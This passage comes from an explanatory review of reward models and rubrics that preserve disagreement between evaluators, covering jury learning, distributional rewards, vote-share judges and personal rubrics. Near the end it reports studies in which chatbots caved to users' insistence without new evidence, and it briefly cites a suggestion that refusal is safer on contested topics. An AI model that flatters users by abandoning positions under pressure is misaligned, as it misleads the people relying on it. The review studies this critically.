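3. The program draws annotators who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of the 100 averages, so a few badly predicted jurors make little difference.

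Suppose a developer used this method to rate how harmful Daniel's list of mild methods is, and counted an average rating of 1 or more as harmful. The model predicts an average of 1.7 from animal shelter workers and 0.6 from dog trainers.

| Shelter workers | Dog trainers | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | Not harmful |
| 5 | 7 | 1.06 | Harmful |

Changing one seat reverses the verdict, but individual juries would vary around these averages because shelter workers disagree with one another too. If the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1, about 45% of juries with four shelter workers and 58% of juries with five would call the list harmful. Gordon and colleagues' software shows the operator how the sampled juries split and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

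The model's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The improvement was largest for groups whose ratings the standard classifier predicted poorly. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

One objection is that demographic seats encourage stereotyping, because a person in a seat reserved for a conservative or a woman is treated as representing the group, even when many others in it reject that person's view. When Gordon and colleagues gave the model only the annotators' groups, its average error was 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement depended on knowing the individual. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also note that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still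 disagree sharply. Gordon and colleagues reduce the problem by predicting individuals and showing where each juror stands within their group, but they acknowledge that a single median verdict can still hide those differences.

The predictions for individuals are also weak. An average error of 0.61 is large when the threshold is 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 20 ratings are limited evidence of anyone's views. Averaging over a jury reduces the error. On 550 comments that ten people had rated, the model's prediction of their average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. But if its errors about different people were independent, averaging ten of them should have reduced the error to about 0.19 (0.61/√10). The model therefore seems to make some of the same mistakes about many people, and a larger jury would not remove those.

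To see whom people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for a hypothetical platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, the juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The comments affected tended to be more divisive, with two annotators disagreeing 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed and 37.2% of the time about the rest.

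The choice of jurors may not explain all of those changes, because the comparison also replaced one model with another. A better test would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the dataset. The experiment also did not involve chatbot responses. A developer who wanted to use juries as a reward would need to know who cast each vote, and many preference datasets don't record this.

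### A mean and a variance for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues use to predict a spread of scores for each response, doesn't need to know who voted. In its mean-and-variance version, the scores for response A follow a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

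where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until these probabilities fit the votes. A second version, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The predicted spread is meant to represent differences between people or between the standards they applied, so it should not shrink to zero as the developer collects more data. To check whether the spread represented these differences, the researchers calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between responses. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 89% on votes about helpfulness, 77% on votes about harmlessness and 53% on the two sets combined. The lower share on the combined set shows that the model detected more than one standard, even though the votes were not labelled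 by standard.

Zhang and colleagues adapted this approach to use more of what annotators had reported. Instead of training only on which response won, they trained on every annotator's label, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. They treat the difference between one person's scores for A and B as normally distributed, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

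The last term is included because someone who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference.

The table shows the labels this model predicts when A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's.

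| Label | Standard deviation of the difference = 1 | Standard deviation of the difference = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 34% | 19% |
| Tie | 34% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 14% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 2% | 16% |

A has the same average lead in both columns, but the second is the only one where many people strongly prefer B. Training fits the predicted percentages to the percentages of annotators who chose each label.

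Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could predict which response annotators preferred and whether they could identify pairs on which annotators held strong opposing preferences. They scored the second test by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen undivided one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
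|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on wins only | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted shares of ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

Their model predicted preferences as well as an ordinary reward model and was better at finding divided pairs. The model that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating was even better at finding them, but somewhat less accurate at predicting preferences. Only 11% to 15% of pairs were this divided, so a test set of 500 contains about 55 to 75 of them, and each detection score could be off by around four points.

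A detection score of 0.62 is also not much use for identifying individual divided pairs. Suppose 11% of pairs are divided and the model's estimates of division follow normal distributions with equal spread for divided and undivided pairs. A developer who set aside the 10% of pairs with the highest estimates would catch about 18% of the divided pairs, and four out of five of the pairs set aside would not be divided.

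Zhang and colleagues also used the rating model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores chatbots' answers to real requests. Of the 50 prompts predicted to be most divisive, 21 were ones that some chatbots complied with and others refused, and eight were ambiguous. In the 21 cases, the judge always preferred the chatbot that complied. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability. They didn't examine a random sample of prompts, so it isn't clear how much the model helped find them.

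A wide spread doesn't show why people disagree or whether some of them are wrong. If some annotators overlook a false statement in a response and others mark the response down for it, the model would learn to predict a spread, just as it would for Ruth and Daniel. Jury learning has a similar weakness, because a good model of an annotator who regularly misses sarcasm will reproduce those mistakes.

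### What votes don't reveal about the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that votes between pairs of responses can't determine the mean and variance of each response's score. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, the predicted probability that one response beats another stays the same. A developer therefore can't assume that a standard deviation of 2 in one model means more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 in another.

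Votes on a single pair of responses leave even more undetermined. If 60% of evaluators prefer the list of mild methods to the warning, both rows below fit that vote exactly.

| List: mean and standard deviation | Warning: mean and standard deviation | List: 10th percentile | Warning: 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 and 2 | 0 and 1 | −2.00 | −1.28 |
| 0.57 and 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.72 | −2.56 |

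If the developer compares the 10th percentiles to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike, the warning scores higher in the first row and the list scores higher in the second. The vote doesn't show which response is divisive. A real model also learns from other prompts, which narrows the possibilities. Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries between slight and significant preferences help set the scale, but those labels still describe only the difference between two responses.

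Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding labels for individual responses. Each label records whether a response passes a low quality threshold τ₁ and a high one τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard normal distribution that match the shares of people who would pass the response, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of people think the list passes the low one while 50% think it passes the high one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 1. If only 16% thought it passed the high threshold, the standard deviation would be 1 and the mean 0.

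With these extra labels, a small reward model trained on MultiPref chose the better response in RewardBench 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry and 73% for a mean-and-variance model without the labels. But the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or an LLM judge, not from people. The improvement may therefore come from the labeling model's ability to recognize good responses, rather than from a better estimate of how much people disagree. RewardBench can't distinguish between these explanations because it marks one response in each pair as correct.

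### Opinions with more than one peak

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes some disagreements badly. If half of evaluators rate the list 0 and the other half rate it 4, the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 2, a score nobody gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model whose predicted distribution of scores can have several peaks.

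*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique best known from image generators. The model starts with a random number and adjusts it in ten steps, guided by the prompt and response, to produce a score. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any pattern, including two separate clusters.

They compared these scores with HelpSteer2's repeated human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the human one. For helpfulness it was 0.80, against 1.03 for a simple baseline that predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every response. For correctness it was 0.85 against 1.02, although the baseline did slightly better on the other two measures. Even a perfect model would show some distance, because each response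 had only a few ratings.

The model also predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. About 43% of responses had ratings that differed by two or more. Together, these figures imply that people disagreed that much on only 53% of the responses with several predicted peaks. Several peaks are therefore a weak sign of disagreement, and a developer would still need to ask people to find out whether they disagree.

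### Predicting vote shares

Another approach is to predict what share of people would choose each response. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train an LLM judge to state the probability p that a person would prefer response B. The judge's reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the recorded vote was for B and 0 if it was for A. If 60% of people prefer B, always answering 1 earns an average reward of 0.60, while always answering 0.6 earns 0.76, the highest possible average. The judge can therefore learn vote shares even when every prompt has only one vote, provided it sees enough similar prompts.

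With a budget of 50,000 votes, one vote on each of 50,000 prompts worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000. For one judge, the mean squared error was 0.076 with single votes, 0.097 with groups of ten, and 0.126 when the researchers asked the untrained model for a probability. Even the lowest of these corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points, partly because the vote shares used for testing came from only ten votes each.

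Li and colleagues also used votes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen characters, instead of votes from people, so their judge learned how one model simulates disagreement between people. They tested the judge on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had labelled, and it matched the majority more often than GPT-4 did. But they scored it only against the majority's choice, so the test doesn't show whether the predicted shares were right.

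Researchers need to check the predicted majority and the predicted level of disagreement separately. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts 80% of people would choose a label when only 20% would. The variance is 0.16 at either percentage, so the model predicts the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority.

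Halpern and colleagues match vote shares with several reward models instead of one. Each model has its own ranking of responses and a weight, and the combined weight of the models that prefer a response should equal the share of people who prefer it. They train one model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, adjust the weights and repeat. If 60% of people prefer the list, a single ranking that puts it first has a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two models with opposite rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, have no error.

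On four datasets, a group of two to four models was enough to get a lower error than any single ranking could. This comparison counts a single model's preference as all or nothing, so it doesn't show that the group predicts vote shares better than a Bradley-Terry model's probabilities do. The comparison still matters for training, because a chatbot trained on one reward model is pushed towards the response that model scores highest, even if the predicted vote was close.

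The separate models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. As with CoVal's averages, vote totals don't show whether the same people are in the minority each time. Halpern and colleagues explain that once the dataset has dropped annotators' identities, nobody can recover which combinations of views people hold. One of their models might combine Ruth's view of pets with a preference for brevity, even if nobody who shares her view prefers brevity. Jury learning avoids this problem because it keeps each person's ratings together.

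### Choosing a response from a predicted spread

During training, a developer has to turn the predicted spread of scores for each response into a single reward. The mean rule uses the average score. A lower-quantile rule uses a score near the bottom of the distribution, such as the 10th percentile. A worst-group rule averages the scores within each recorded group and uses the lowest average.

Suppose 100 evaluators all give the warning a 5. Most give the list an 8, but some give it a 1. The table shows the winning response, then the scores for the list and the warning.

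| Who gives the list a 1 | Mean | 10th percentile | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, spread evenly across the recorded groups | List (6.6 to 5) | Warning (1 to 5) | List (6.6 to 5) |
| 20 shelter workers, who are a recorded group | List (6.6 to 5) | Warning (1 to 5) | Warning (1 to 5) |
| 5 shelter workers, who are a recorded group | List (7.65 to 5) | List (8 to 5) | Warning (1 to 5) |

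The mean lets a large, satisfied majority outweigh a minority, although a minority with extreme enough scores can still decide the outcome. The 10th percentile protects any minority of more than 10%, whether or not anyone has recorded what its members have in common. The worst-group rule can protect a much smaller minority, but only if the developer has recorded the right group. This rule is also sensitive to noise, because a few careless ratings can change the average of a group of five.

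A poor estimate of the distribution's shape can also change the result. In the first two rows, the list's scores have a mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 2.8. A developer who assumed a normal distribution with those values would calculate a 25th percentile of 4.7 and choose the warning. The actual 25th percentile is 8, which favours the list.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a very cautious rule on the trick prompts described earlier, scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution instead of the mean. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined votes preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. With the mean, the distributional models did worse, at 30.5% for the mean-and-variance version and 32.1% for the categorical one. The cautious rule lowered these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%, so the benefit came from the rule and not from predicting a spread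 alone. Under the rule, accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell from 68.4% to 66.4% for the mean-and-variance version and stayed at 66.2% for the categorical one.

Wang and colleagues tried a milder rule, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, which chose better responses than the mean alone in all nine of their comparisons, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also found that lower quantiles selected better responses, as judged by another reward model. These tests all assume that some responses are simply better, so they support caution as a way to avoid mistakes, not as a fair way to settle disagreements.

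Caution can suppress legitimate disagreement. If Ruth strongly dislikes the list and Daniel only mildly dislikes the warning, a lower-quantile rule will choose the warning even if most people agree with Daniel, as long as enough people agree with Ruth to affect the quantile. Across many prompts, the chatbot would learn to give answers that few people strongly dislike. The reward model would still predict disagreement about the list, but pet owners would rarely see the list.

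Halpern and colleagues suggest ways to avoid choosing one winner. A developer could train a separate chatbot on each reward model. The developer could then show users several answers, combine the answers into one, let users choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random according to the weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, random selection would give 60% of pet owners the list and 40% the warning. Both views would reach users, but each owner's advice would depend on chance. Halpern and colleagues recommend random selection mainly for creative work, and say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive subjects.

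## Rubric methods that preserve differences between evaluators

A distributional reward model may predict that people will disagree about Daniel's list without showing which consideration divides them. A rubric can show this if the developer lets part of it vary from person to person. Some methods give everyone the same criteria but allow different weights, verdicts and ways of using the scale. Others let the criteria differ too.

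### The pet question under four rubrics

The shared rubric for the pet question weights discouraging harm at 1.0, answering the user at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3. With personal weights, Ruth keeps these numbers and Daniel swaps the first two. With personal verdicts, Daniel also judges that the list of mild methods discourages harm, because he expects the owner to do something worse without it.

Finally, suppose each of them writes a new rubric, again with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Ruth wants a response that gives no help with hitting an animal, suggests a way to train the pet without punishment, and is clear. Daniel wants one that will probably reduce the harm this owner does, answers what the user asked, and is clear.

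| What can vary | Ruth: warning, list | Daniel: warning, list | Differences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.50 | None |
| Weights | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.65 | Weighting |
| Weights and verdicts | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.50, 1.00 | Weighting and application |
| The whole rubric | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.15, 1.00 | Criterion choice, weighting and application |

A rubric can match one of a person's preferences without capturing the reason for it. Daniel's own weights are enough to give him his preferred winner, but the last two rows matter if a third response clearly describes severe beatings. With personal weights alone, a shared judge rules that neither the mild list nor the severe one discourages harm, so Daniel's score for both is 0.65. With his own verdicts, the mild list scores 1.00 and the severe one 0.65. His own rubric widens the gap by lowering the severe list to 0.50.

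### Shared criteria with personal scores

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) gives all evaluators the same questions but lets other parts of the evaluation vary between them. Its nine questions cover conversations in which a chatbot helps someone with Microsoft's cloud software. Eight are about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth is about how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4. An LLM answers each question separately, and the method records the probability the LLM gives to each possible answer.

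A small neural network then converts this list of probabilities, x, into a prediction for evaluator a. Leaving out constant terms, the steps are

z_1 = σ((W_1 + W_1^a) · x),

z_2 = σ((W_2 + W_2^a) · z_1),

prediction for question i = softmax((V_i + V_i^a) · z_2).

All evaluators share the parameters W_1, W_2 and V_i, while each evaluator has their own parameters, marked a. If Daniel's personal parameters were all zero, the network would predict the same answers for him as for a typical evaluator. Training moves these parameters away from zero where his answers differ. Because the function σ is curved, the effect of one criterion can depend on another, as in Amira's view that advice is useful only with a warning. Softmax turns the final numbers into a probability for each possible score, and the prediction is the average of the scores weighted by these probabilities.

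The researchers trained the network on simulated conversations. Each of 24 professional annotators rated about 31 of them, giving 741 sets of answers. For the test, 13 of the annotators then held 223 conversations with real chatbots and rated them. The table shows how well different versions predicted overall satisfaction in the test. Error is root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses than to small ones.

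| Version | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM's own answer about satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That answer, adjusted for each evaluator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, with one adjustment for everyone | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine answers, adjusted for each evaluator | 0.42 | 0.35 |

When the network was adjusted for each evaluator, adding the eight extra criteria cut the error from 0.78 to 0.42. When it used all nine answers, adjusting it for each evaluator cut the error from 0.60 to 0.42. Measured by correlation, neither change improved the predictions much without the other. Separate criteria therefore helped the network represent differences between people, presumably because one overall answer contains little information about why two evaluators would disagree.

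The sizes of these errors are doubtful. On the simulated conversations, the full version had an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40. Always guessing the average score gives an error of 0.82, so Hashemi and colleagues say their network explains about three quarters of the variance in scores. But a correlation of 0.40 can explain at most 16% of the variance, so the error should be at least about 0.75. The two figures can't both be correct for the same set of scores, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the gaps between them.

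Another test helps show which differences matter. The researchers had the network predict people's overall scores for the simulated conversations from their answers to the eight specific questions.

| What the network had | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Other evaluators' answers | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| The evaluator's own answers | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Own answers and a personal correction for the scale | 0.27 | 0.52 |
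| Own answers and personal parameters throughout | 0.24 | 0.61 |

The first improvement comes from differences in how people apply the criteria, the second from differences in how they use the scale, and the third mostly from differences in how they combine the criteria. The scale correction can raise, lower or stretch one person's predicted scores but can't reverse their order. It reduced the error more than either other step but improved the correlation less. A developer who only needs to know which response a person prefers can therefore mostly ignore the scale and concentrate on verdicts and weights.

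The network predicted scores for conversations it had not seen in training, and random slips don't carry over to new conversations, so the gains from personal parameters must come partly from stable differences between evaluators. The gain from people's own answers is harder to interpret because each person answered all nine questions in one sitting, so a good mood could have raised every answer.

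Hashemi and colleagues' method has two drawbacks for anyone who wants to contest a standard. Everyone has to use the same nine questions, and the personal weights are stored in a neural network, so Daniel could not see or correct the weight given to citations in predicting his scores. A developer also has to decide what to do with 24 predicted scores. The researchers suggest averaging the scores of trusted evaluators, or taking the highest score when lawyers want to review any document that one of them might find relevant. Because an average of 3 can hide one evaluator who would give a 2 and another who would give a 4, they suggest that developers look at the separate scores as well.

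A developer can't preserve a group's judgment by recording its criteria and having other people apply them. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that annotators without the relevant expertise often disagreed when applying such criteria, such as whether the pattern on a guide cane was "too decorative" or whether a Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, was long and narrow enough. The people who designed the rubrics could often draw on visual cues and past ratings from community members that the written criteria left out. Storing some of those ratings as examples would preserve more of the community's standard than the written criteria alone.

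### Criteria learned from a person's writing

A developer could also infer each person's criteria from what they have written. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, do this in three steps:

1. A language model reads some of a user's past texts and proposes criteria, each covering a single feature of style, structure or content.
2. The method checks every criterion against those texts and discards any that too few of them meet. At the strictest setting, all of them must meet it.
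3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for criteria that the user's next text meets better than imitations by other models do.

The researchers tested the rubrics on the most recent text by each of several thousand users. A text passed only if it met every criterion in that user's rubric.

| Task | User's own text | Best imitation | Generic model response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 91% | 27% |
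| Reddit posts | 85% | 77% | 22% |
| News headlines | 83% | 81% | 33% |

The rubrics easily separated users' texts from generic ones but barely separated them from the best imitations, which came from models trained on users' past writing. The small gaps may mean that the imitations were good. When the researchers left out the comparison with imitations and rewarded only criteria that the user's own text met, the model learned to write criteria that almost any text could pass. On the Amazon task, every user's text and nearly every other response passed.

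These rubrics also leave out some kinds of preference. The second step removes criteria that depend on context. At the strictest setting, it would remove any criterion about survival rates for the cancer patient who wanted them in one conversation but not the next. The third step gives little reward for criteria such as accuracy, which a good imitation also meets, so a rubric of this kind needs to be used alongside a shared one. People also don't always want to read what they would write. Daniel might write long, chatty reviews and still want a chatbot to answer him in two sentences.

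### Criteria that people write and revise

Asking people for their criteria avoids having to guess them from their writing. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users choose criteria, describe three to six levels of quality for each, and set the weights. An LLM scores a text with the rubric. It also scores the rubric itself against a "rubric-of-rubrics", which covers whether the criteria suit the task, whether the levels are distinct, and whether the wording describes them well. The tool therefore applies a common standard to how rubrics are written, but users decide which qualities matter.

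In one experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics for social media adverts and student speeches. Rubrics written with the full tool, which included explanations and suggested rewrites, averaged 86 out of 100, compared with 80 for people who saw only scores on the rubric-of-rubrics and 78 for people who got general comments. But an LLM gave these scores using the same standard as the feedback, so the result shows that people learned to satisfy the standard, not that their rubrics matched their own judgment any better. People who used the full tool also didn't feel significantly more in control than the others.

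The tool can suggest criteria and describe every level, which might lead people towards similar rubrics. The study did not measure how much the rubrics differed. A researcher could check for this effect by having some people write rubrics without suggestions, then comparing every rubric with its author's holistic judgments of new responses, as in the earlier test of Daniel's rubric.

Six other people wrote a rubric, used it to evaluate a text and revised it an average of 1.9 times. One noticed that a criterion called "Organization" was also affecting the marks for grammar, and narrowed it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this kind of change "criteria drift". People need criteria before they can grade, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria also depend on which responses a person has seen, such as the item about excessive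 information that Viswanathan and colleagues added after seeing their chatbot's overviews.

Drift can look like disagreement between evaluators. Suppose Daniel grades 50 responses and adds the criterion "says when to see a trainer" after the twentieth. His first 20 scores and his last 30 follow different rubrics. If Ruth had the new criterion from the start, comparing their scores on the first 20 would show a disagreement that no longer exists. Daniel would have to regrade those 20 before the developer could compare his standard with hers.

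The revised rubric may not always be better. Daniel may have noticed something he cared about all along, or he may have got used to what the chatbot tends to produce. A researcher could test this by showing two groups the same responses in different orders. If the groups' final criteria depended heavily on the order, the procedure would be causing part of the drift. Revising criteria is also tiring. One of Bai and colleagues' participants said that judging the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two".

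### Several authors and one score

A developer who can't ask thousands of people for rubrics might simulate a few points of view. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have one LLM write criteria separately in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role weights its criteria from 1 to 3. The method then combines the criteria, removes exact duplicates and calculates the weighted share that a response meets.

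Using five roles produces criteria that a single author misses. When a user asked for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, the ordinary rubric rewarded a response for listing them all, while the five-role rubric rewarded it for acknowledging that the task was impractical. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, one small model picked the better response 51.2% of the time with the five-role rubric and 40.3% with a rubric from one generic author. Combining five rubrics from the generic author raised accuracy only from 40.3% to 43.9%, so the variety of roles mattered more than the number of criteria.

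Fu and colleagues deliberately keep conflicting criteria, but these can still cancel out in the final score. Suppose one role writes "gives specific methods of discipline" with weight a, another writes "gives no specific methods" with weight b, and the total weight is T. A response that lists methods gains a/T, and one that gives a warning instead gains b/T. Their scores then differ by (a − b)/T, as they would if the rubric had one criterion with weight a − b and the same total. If the weights are equal, the disagreement doesn't affect which response wins, as happened with evenly divided ratings in CoVal. Readers can still see both criteria in the rubric, but a chatbot trained on the score learns nothing from the conflict.

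Adding the roles together also gives more influence to roles that write more criteria. Each role typically writes three to seven. If the average weights are similar, a role that writes seven has more than twice the influence of one that writes three, although nobody decided that its view should count for more.

Fu and colleagues also had an LLM merge similar criteria and remove conflicting ones. For three models, this lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 6.5 points on RewardBench 2 and by 8.0 to 13.2 points on another benchmark, JudgeBench. The researchers suggest that merging may "suppress legitimate differences between evaluative perspectives". The drop could also come from removing repeated criteria, which had given extra weight to points that several roles considered important. Every pair in JudgeBench has one objectively correct response, so the drop there shows that merging discarded useful information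 but can't show whether it discarded legitimate disagreement.

The roles are also a poor substitute for people who disagree. The instructions for the user role describe someone who uses AI for more than eight hours a day and resents excessive hedging. That person might side with Daniel on the pet question, but none of the five roles has Ruth's moral objection. Storing a separate score for each role would reveal conflicts between the roles, but only those the LLM had written down.

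### Reporting a score for each perspective

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, propose reporting several scores, each labelled with the standard behind it. In their example, they wanted to measure how often a chatbot in an argument changed position for a good reason and how often it gave in to pressure, but people disagree about what counts as a good reason. A strict rubric might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while a permissive one might also accept lived experience or moral intuition. A developer could report the score under each rubric and treat the gap between the scores as information about the conversation.

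The last row of the table for the pet question is a small report of this kind. The warning scores 0.65 by Ruth's standard and 0.15 by Daniel's, while the list scores 0.15 and 1.00. The averages, 0.40 for the warning and about 0.58 for the list, would show a modest advantage for the list and hide how strongly the two standards conflict.

Vishwarupe and colleagues used one rubric and three coders in their experiment. At first the coders disagreed too often about which changes of position were principled, so the researchers required a supporting quotation for every "principled" verdict and told coders to choose "capitulation" when the reason was ambiguous. Kappa for this judgment rose from below 0.7 to 0.74, partly because doubtful cases now counted as capitulation. The paper calls its rates of principled revision upper bounds, but this rule makes them more like lower bounds. Separate scores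 under strict and permissive rules would have shown how much the choice of rule mattered.

Someone still has to choose the perspectives, and a report with 50 of them would be hard to use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently, before deciding what a system should do about it. With that record, a developer could group people who consistently judge alike and report one score for each group. The groups would then be based on people's judgments rather than the developer's assumptions about them. The developer still has to choose a reward for training, but reporting the scores lets other people see which perspective that choice favoured.

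### Data, comparison and flattery

Personal rubrics need a lot of information about each person. Hashemi and colleagues' evaluators each answered nine questions about each of 31 conversations, or about 280 questions, which is still a small sample. If Daniel really passes half of all responses on some criterion, an estimate from 31 responses has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the developer could easily mistake his rate for 40% or 60%. The network reduces this problem by starting from what all evaluators have in common. Hashemi and colleagues suggest it could also share information between similar people, but this risks the stereotyping that critics of jury learning worry about.

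More data doesn't help much if a person's preferences keep changing. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) adapts a universal rubric to each user, to help an AI system decide what to remember about them. The researchers divided 20 test users into four groups by how often they used the system and how much their preferences changed. Personal criteria lowered performance by 4.4 points for frequent users with changeable preferences, possibly because the evidence about them went out of date quickly. With about five users in each group, this is only weak evidence that a shared rubric can work better for some people than an outdated personal one.

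Scores from different rubrics are also hard to compare. If a chatbot averages 0.80 on Ruth's rubric and 0.60 on Daniel's, it may suit Ruth better, or her criteria may be easier to meet. If a developer added the scores together, people could gain influence by writing criteria that only their favourite response would pass. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which evaluates role-playing chatbots, scores each conversation with both a personal rubric and shared ones. The shared scores allow comparisons across users, and the personal score measures how well the chatbot suits the individual.

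Personal criteria are less necessary where people mostly want the same things. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about a user chose the response that fitted the user's personal rubric 70–75% of the time. Many personal criteria overlapped with general qualities such as clear structure and actionable advice. A method for learning individual preferences should therefore have to beat 75% on this benchmark, not the 50% expected from guessing.

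A chatbot trained on personal rubrics might also learn to flatter. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two older models in conversations where the user made a contestable claim and then insisted on it without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81% of 100. Coders judged only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's to be principled. Both models did this without personal rubrics, and a reward based on each user's approval could make the problem worse. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that developers could use predictions of individual preferences to keep people engaged by confirming their biases or provoking outrage.

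This kind of flattery preserves disagreement across users but hides it from each of them. If the chatbot always gives Ruth warnings and Daniel lists, neither sees the other's view. An explicit rubric at least lets people ask for something different. Daniel could write "tells me when there is a good argument against my view", and the chatbot would score higher by disagreeing with him. A rubric inferred from his past writing or approvals would probably miss that wish.

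### Criteria to hold fixed

A developer has good reasons to keep some criteria the same for everyone. A user who likes confident answers should not be able to give a false statement about a drug a high score by giving accuracy no weight. A user's rubric may also ignore the interests of others, including those who can't write a rubric, such as a pet. Hashemi and colleagues predicted user satisfaction but advise against making it the goal of development, because an evaluation should also cover false information and harm to third parties. Qiu and colleagues recommend extra safety filters so that personal criteria don't promote discriminatory or harmful content.

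How a developer combines fixed and personal criteria matters as much as which criteria they choose. Suppose a false response scores 0 on the fixed criteria and 1.0 on a user's personal ones, while a true response scores 1.0 and 0.4. If the fixed criteria have 20% of the weight, the false response scores higher overall, at 0.80 to 0.52. The developer could instead use a gate, which gives a response its personal score if it meets every fixed criterion and 0 otherwise. The true response would then score 0.4 and the false one 0.

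A gate can also suppress disagreement more completely than a weighted sum. Ruth might say that "discourages harm to the animal" is a safety criterion and belongs among the fixed criteria. If the judge applied it as before, Daniel's list would score 0 whatever he thought of it. A narrower criterion, such as "describes nothing that would injure the animal", could protect the pet and leave the rest of the dispute to personal rubrics. Ruth and Daniel could probably both accept it, though they might still disagree about borderline methods.

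Factual criteria need similar care, because an item can look factual and still exclude a defensible answer, as the dose in the sodium bicarbonate rubric did. To reduce this risk, a developer can ask informed people who disagree about other things whether they accept the wording of a fixed criterion and apply it the same way. If some still object after careful thought, the developer may have to overrule them to protect other people, but can record their objections as a court records a dissent.
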